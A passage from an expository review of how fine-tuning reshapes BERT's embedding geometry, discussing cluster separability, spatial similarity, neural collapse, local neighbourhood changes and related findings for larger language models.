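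BERT's design also limits rescaling. Each layer ends with layer normalisation, which brings every embedding to a standard size, apart from some learned adjustments. The cloud of embeddings can still expand around its own centre, and a uniform expansion also leaves separability unchanged.

One remedy is to compare the gap between clusters with the spread inside them. A gap of 10 is large if each cluster is 1 wide, but small if each is 50 wide. In the 2022 paper, Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning brings points with the same label closer together, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they ignored the structure within each cluster. Their released code saves the mean and maximum distance between points in each cluster, but they don't report these numbers in the paper.

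A falling cluster count also doesn't show that points with the same label have moved closer together. In the earlier example with circles and squares, removing one square let all four circles merge into one cluster, even though no circle had moved.

The *silhouette score*, which is unaffected by scale, has given mixed results in newer models. It compares a point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) applies it to emotion categories before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The score rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four scores are close to zero, so the categories overlapped heavily. Instruction tuning does not train the model on emotion labels, so this comparison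 is closer to the cross-task test than to ordinary fine-tuning on a labelled task.

Larger distances between labels in the training data also don't guarantee better accuracy on new items. A large enough network can memorise random labels. If BERT were fine-tuned to do so, its training clusters would probably move apart too, but its accuracy on new items would be no better than chance. Wide gaps are useful only if new items fall on the correct side of them. Accuracy did rise in 24 of the 25 pairings, so fine-tuning usually helped, but the training distances alone don't show that.

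### Why separable labels keep moving

Zhou and Srikumar call their findings surprising because moving labels is unnecessary when a linear classifier can already separate them. The movement is less puzzling given that fine-tuning normally adds an output layer, which computes a score for each label from the embedding. This layer starts with random weights, so it makes many errors at first even if a perfect set of weights exists. Training corrects those errors by changing the output layer and BERT together, which moves the embeddings from the start.

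The movement also continues after the errors are gone. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for two labels is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−g))

where g is the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. The answer is correct whenever g is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as g grows. It is 0.127 when g is 2 and 0.007 when g is 5, and it never reaches zero. Training can widen the gap in scores by enlarging the weights of the output layer or by moving the embeddings, and fine-tuning does both.

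Items with small gaps, which are nearest to the boundary, also have the largest effect on each training step, because the loss is about 18 times as steep at a gap of 2 as at a gap of 5.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out where this leads for a linear classifier. If the labels are separable, scaling up weights that separate them always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin, although the loss has no explicit margin term. This convergence is very slow. For almost every dataset, the error in direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

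This theorem does not fully explain Zhou and Srikumar's result. It describes a classifier trained on points that do not move, so the distance between the clusters stays the same. The classifier finds the widest boundary within the existing gap, whereas fine-tuning widens the gap. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam changes the outcome.

Later theory covers networks that learn their embeddings. *Position* (2026) describes how Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to deep *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In their experiments on small image classifiers, margins continued to grow after the training errors had disappeared. BERT is not homogeneous, partly because of layer normalisation, so their result applies to it only by analogy.

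### Neural collapse and its limits

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe a more extreme outcome. They trained 480 image classifiers for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the classifiers got nearly all the training images right. In the last layer before the output, points with the same label moved closer to their average. The averages moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, as far apart as those conditions allow, so the averages for three labels would form an equilateral triangle.

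Such a *neural collapse* would support both parts of Zhou and Srikumar's account, because the gaps would widen while the clusters tightened, which rescaling could not produce. But they fine-tuned BERT-base on the role task for only about 400 updates, in three passes through the data, so it probably stopped well short of collapse.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked directly for collapse in BERT-base. They fine-tuned it to detect toxic comments and, separately, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The ratio of variation within labels to variation between them fell during the first few passes through the training data, then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. This fits a modest early tightening but not a full collapse.

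The test may have missed some of the effect. Hill and colleagues measured vectors of 98,304 or 168,960 numbers, which is exactly 128 or 220 embeddings of 768 numbers each, so they seem to have joined the embeddings of all the words in a text. A BERT classifier usually uses just one embedding per text, and that one could collapse while the others still vary.

They also retrained the output layer alone on frozen embeddings, which is close to the situation in Soudry's theorem. On the toxic comments, the layer had still not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. Margins also predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.06 for groups of toxic comments, and from 0.21 to 0.50 for the sentence pairs. These correlations come from only three random seeds, but they give little support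 to the idea that a wider minimum margin means better accuracy.

Ordinary language-model training has a stronger obstacle to collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, treated each possible next word as a label and studied 14 pre-trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts with the same next word made up 79–91% of the variation in 13 of the models and 69% in the remaining model.

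Abrahao also proved that, for a category of two words, some of this variation in the embeddings must remain if the context affects which word is more likely. Without this variation, the output layer would give the same probabilities in every context. For two words that are equally likely on average, the spread of the embeddings must be at least 4I/R², where I is the amount of information that the context provides about the choice and R is the largest allowed difference between the two words' output weights. Fine-tuning on a task with one correct label per item does not require the probabilities to vary in this way, so the result does not rule out collapse there.

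Collapse also depends on the training method. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran about 3,900 experiments on image classifiers. They found that, at least in training runs of practical length, collapse requires *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam often led to collapse, but AdamW, a version that applies the decay separately, did not. In one comparison, the relative variation within labels fell by more than 97% with both methods, but the label averages were less evenly arranged with AdamW. Zhou and Srikumar report using Adam and list no weight decay, so there is little reason to expect full collapse in their models.

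*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which greater collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. One reason may be that full collapse makes all labels equally distant from one another. Before fine-tuning, similar meanings of a preposition may lie closer together than unrelated ones, but full collapse would erase that difference.

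## The claim that fine-tuning preserves the original arrangement

In their 2022 paper, Zhou and Srikumar argue that fine-tuning adjusts BERT's embeddings to a task while largely preserving their original spatial structure. In their account, labels move apart but largely keep their relative positions, much as towns do when a map is enlarged.

### Spatial similarity

Their evidence is a measure called *spatial similarity*. They list the cluster distance for every pair of labels before and after fine-tuning, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists. For a task with n labels, each list has n(n − 1)/2 distances. The method needs exactly one cluster per label, which rules out question classification.

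Suppose a task has three labels. A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. If fine-tuning doubles these distances to 6, 8 and 10, the spatial similarity is 1, the highest possible value, because uniform scaling doesn't affect the measure. If the distances become 9, 8 and 10 instead, the similarity is only 0.5, and A and C have replaced A and B as the closest pair.

The square of a correlation is the proportion of the variation in one list that a straight-line formula can predict from the other. A similarity of 0.5 therefore means the old distances account for a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

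Adding the same amount to every distance does not change the correlation either. Distances of 103, 104 and 105 would also give a similarity of 1, although the three labels would be almost equally far apart. The score can therefore be high even when most of the contrast between close and distant labels has been lost.

### Do the higher layers change only slightly?

In BERT-base, the similarity between the fine-tuned higher layers and their original versions stayed above 0.5 on all four tasks with separable labels. Zhou and Srikumar call this surprisingly high. They conclude that even the higher layers do not change arbitrarily, and say informally that they change only "slightly".

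The first conclusion is reasonable, because a random rearrangement of the labels would probably give a much lower correlation. That correlation might not be zero, since common labels tend to lie close to their neighbours in any embedding. Comparing BERT with an unrelated model would show how much correlation this produces.

"Slightly" understates the change when the similarity is near 0.5, which leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The measure also covers only distances between labels, so it can't show that individual data points kept their positions. But the learning rate was unusually high, and gentler fine-tuning might preserve more of the original arrangement.

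The lower layers changed less than the upper ones. For part-of-speech tagging, Zhou and Srikumar calculated how far and in what direction each label's centre had moved, then projected these movements onto two dimensions. The projections spanned about 4 by 6 units in layer 2 and 25 by 20 units in layer 12. In the lower layers, most labels except interjections and symbols also moved in a few shared directions. Labels that move together stay the same distance apart, so this movement barely affects spatial similarity.

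Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, had already found that the top layers change most. They compared individual words and word pieces instead of labels. They took 5,000 of these from Wikipedia sentences, calculated the similarity of every pair before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities.

The depth of the change depended on the task. After BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. A model for answering questions about a passage stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. A model for grammatical parsing began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

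The 0.84 result is better evidence of preservation than Zhou and Srikumar's because it is based on millions of word pairs. But it comes from Wikipedia text, which resembles BERT's original training data. The embeddings changed considerably more on text from the fine-tuning task.

Merchant and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models had lost linguistic information. They trained new probes for eight properties, including parts of speech and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The largest loss was 2.9 points, compared with losses of 6 to 41 points for a BERT with random weights. This shows that the information survived, but it doesn't show that the arrangement did, because a new probe can find the same information even if the clusters have moved to entirely different places.

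### Training and test sets drift apart

Zhou and Srikumar also used spatial similarity to compare the training and test sets within one embedding. They ran DirectProbe on each set separately and correlated the two lists of label distances. Their appendix gives results before and after fine-tuning for 16 pairings of model and task. Fine-tuning lowered the similarity in all 16 and the accuracy in only one. The table shows the results for two of the models.

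| Model and task | Training–test similarity | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, part of speech | 0.96 → 0.72 | 94.26% → 95.43% | +1.17 |
| BERT-small, dependency | 0.93 → 0.78 | 92.93% → 94.48% | +1.55 |
| BERT-small, preposition function | 0.82 → 0.44 | 86.26% → 85.08% | −1.18 |
| BERT-small, preposition role | 0.84 → 0.54 | 74.22% → 74.57% | +0.35 |
| BERT-base, part of speech | 0.97 → 0.70 | 93.39% → 95.68% | +2.29 |
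| BERT-base, dependency | 0.92 → 0.76 | 89.39% → 94.76% | +5.37 |
| BERT-base, preposition function | 0.84 → 0.57 | 87.75% → 89.58% | +1.83 |
| BERT-base, preposition role | 0.82 → 0.52 | 74.49% → 81.14% | +6.65 |

One likely reason for the divergence is that fine-tuning acts directly on the training items. A test item moves to the right place only if the model has learned something that also applies to new items. A test item that lands among points with another label stretches its own label's hull towards them and shrinks the distance between the two labels. The preposition test set is small for its number of labels, so a few misplaced items could change many distances.

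Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in only one case, BERT-small on preposition function, by about five test items. That case had the lowest training–test similarity after fine-tuning, at 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that limiting the divergence between training and test sets might help ensure that fine-tuning improves accuracy, but they say that one exception is not enough to explain the harm.

The other cases give the conjecture little support. For BERT-base on preposition roles, similarity fell to 0.52, the second-lowest value, but accuracy rose by 6.65 points, the largest gain of the 16. For BERT-small on the same task, similarity fell by the same amount, but accuracy rose by only 0.35 points. Across all 16 cases, the correlation between the fall in similarity and the change in accuracy is only −0.20. Without the one harmful case, it is 0.05.

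### How local structure can change within a stable arrangement

Srikumar and Zhou also worked on *TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a visual tool for studying smaller neighbourhoods of embeddings. It divides the embeddings into overlapping bands by distance from the origin, then groups nearby points within each band. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and a line joins two nodes if their groups share any points.

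The researchers measured how well each group keeps to one label:

purity = 1 − H(labels in the group) / H(an even mix of labels)

H is entropy, which is zero when all the labels are the same and rises as they become more mixed. In a task with four labels, a group split evenly between two of them has an entropy of 1 bit, half the 2 bits of an even mix of all four, so its purity is 0.5.

Before BERT-base was fine-tuned on preposition roles, the graphs for layers 9 and 12 each contained one large chain of mostly mixed groups and some scattered single nodes. Afterwards, they contained many separate chains, each with mostly one label. The layer 1 graph did not visibly change. The labels were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, even though many neighbourhoods were mixed.

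Rathore and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between average purity in layer 9 and accuracy on unseen items. But both rise during fine-tuning, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

A small example shows how neighbourhoods can change while the overall arrangement stays the same. Suppose each of three labels has two points on a line:

| | Label A | Label B | Label C | Gaps A–B, B–C, A–C |
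|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 and 3 | 4 and 7 | 12 and 15 | 1, 5, 9 |
| After | 0 and 1 | 8 and 9 | 24 and 25 | 7, 15, 23 |

The spatial similarity is exactly 1 because the gaps increase in equal steps both before and after. But the nearest neighbour of A's second point has changed from a B point, 1 away, to the other A point. The two points in any cluster could also swap places without changing the score.

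Some detail within labels seems to survive fine-tuning. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa, Rathore and colleagues found a chain of uses of "as", all labeled Identity. Uses in a clause at the front of the sentence were at one end, and other uses were farther along. The labels do not make this distinction, so it probably came from the original training.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, report a "massive change" in local structure. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. Before fine-tuning, words of similar frequency tended to lie close together, whether or not their meanings were related. Afterwards, these frequency-based groupings had disappeared.

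They also divided the embeddings into 27 clusters and moved every cluster's centre to the same point, which erased the clusters' relative positions. This raised untuned BERT's rank correlation with human ratings from 54 to 68 on a scale of 100. After fine-tuning, the same step lowered the correlation from 84 to 80, so the clusters' positions, which had hurt performance before fine-tuning, now helped it.

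This result limits the preservation claim but does not directly contradict it. Rajaee and Pilehvar found their clusters without using labels. Their task has a continuous score instead of categories, so spatial similarity cannot be calculated for it. Fine-tuning could remove the effects of word frequency and still keep similar preposition meanings close together.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

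Even if fine-tuning preserves the arrangement of the training data, it might not preserve the arrangement of unfamiliar inputs. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning a whole image model with training only a linear output layer on frozen embeddings. Fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the training data (85.1% versus 82.9% on average). It was less accurate on images from different sources, such as photographs when the model had been trained on sketches (59.3% versus 66.2%).

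Their explanation starts from a simplified model with two linear layers. The first turns an input into an embedding, and the second turns the embedding into an answer. Each training step changes the first layer only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so an input at right angles to all the training inputs keeps its old embedding. The second layer adapts to the new embeddings of the training inputs and no longer suits the unchanged embedding of such an input.

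In one of Kumar and colleagues' real image models, the embeddings of familiar images moved by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. When they trained the output layer first and then fine-tuned the whole model, the embeddings moved less than a tenth as far, and average accuracy was higher on both familiar images (85.7%) and unfamiliar ones (68.9%). Much of the movement in ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from starting with a random output layer, at least in these models.

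Fine-tuning beat the frozen embeddings on unfamiliar images when the original embeddings were poorer or the new images closely resembled the training data. These experiments did not include BERT, but Merchant and colleagues' finding that its embeddings change less on unfamiliar text is consistent with the same explanation. Embeddings of unfamiliar inputs may stay close to their original positions because the model has not adapted to them, so less movement is not always a good sign.

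### Newer and larger models

More recent work on BERT and RoBERTa suggests that the training method can matter more than the starting arrangement. In *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance*, Yavas, Bernard and colleagues (2025) trained both models to recognise broad categories of word meaning, such as animals and artefacts. They compared ordinary classification with *contrastive learning*, which directly pulls words of the same category together and pushes other words away.

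Before training, the average similarity between words of the same category was 0.33 in BERT and 0.83 in RoBERTa. After contrastive learning, it was 0.72 and 0.71. Ordinary classification also brought the averages closer together, to 0.52 and 0.67. Yavas and colleagues kept the first eight layers frozen, so changes in the top four were enough to produce this. But these averages don't measure which categories lie near one another, so each model could have kept its own arrangement of categories while the averages converged.

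Studies of large generative models often use *centred kernel alignment*, which compares the relationships among a set of inputs in two models. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation, shifting and uniform scaling. The method needs no labels, which makes it closer to Merchant and colleagues' measure than to spatial similarity. The directions with the most variation dominate the score, so a high value can hide smaller changes.

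*PRISM* (2026) applies this measure to three large models, including versions of LLaMA-3.1 and Granite-3.3. Each went through mid-training, an extra stage after the original training, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The versions before and after reinforcement learning scored above 0.998 in every layer when compared with each other. Mid-training accounted for nearly all the change from the original model, and the pattern of that change differed from model to model.

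Zhou and Srikumar used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed correct answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used unrelated text to measure how much each input's close neighbours stayed the same after training. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models also lost more of their earlier abilities than the reinforcement-learning models did at the same performance on the new task.

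Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself, which keeps the changes in its output small. Supervised answers can be very different from what the model would have produced. Of the results for large models, this one is the most relevant to BERT. It suggests that supervised fine-tuning can change local structure considerably, but it does not measure whether labels keep their relative positions.

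The amount of change also depends on the task and the data. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that the final layer stayed close to the original on two paraphrase-recognition tasks. On tasks about sentiment and grammatical acceptability, the upper layers moved farther from the original as the researchers allowed larger updates. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), versions of Llama-3-8B that diverged more from the original tended to fit their further training data better but predict held-out text worse, though the correlation with the held-out results was only 0.35.

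Some measurements give little information about arrangement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of a robot-control model and finds the largest differences in the final third of its layers. It compares each layer's average activity over 50 images, which could stay the same even if every image's representation moved.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, examined four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used each model's output layer to read answers from its intermediate layers, and found that fine-tuning improved these answers mainly in the later layers. This agrees with the results for BERT, but the method measures how easily the model can produce an answer from each layer, not how the embeddings are arranged.

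Li and colleagues also estimated which parts of each fine-tuned model mattered most to its performance by calculating how corrupting the signals between parts would change the output. The layers that contained the most important parts were generally not those that changed most, so the size of a layer's change is a poor guide to its importance for the task.
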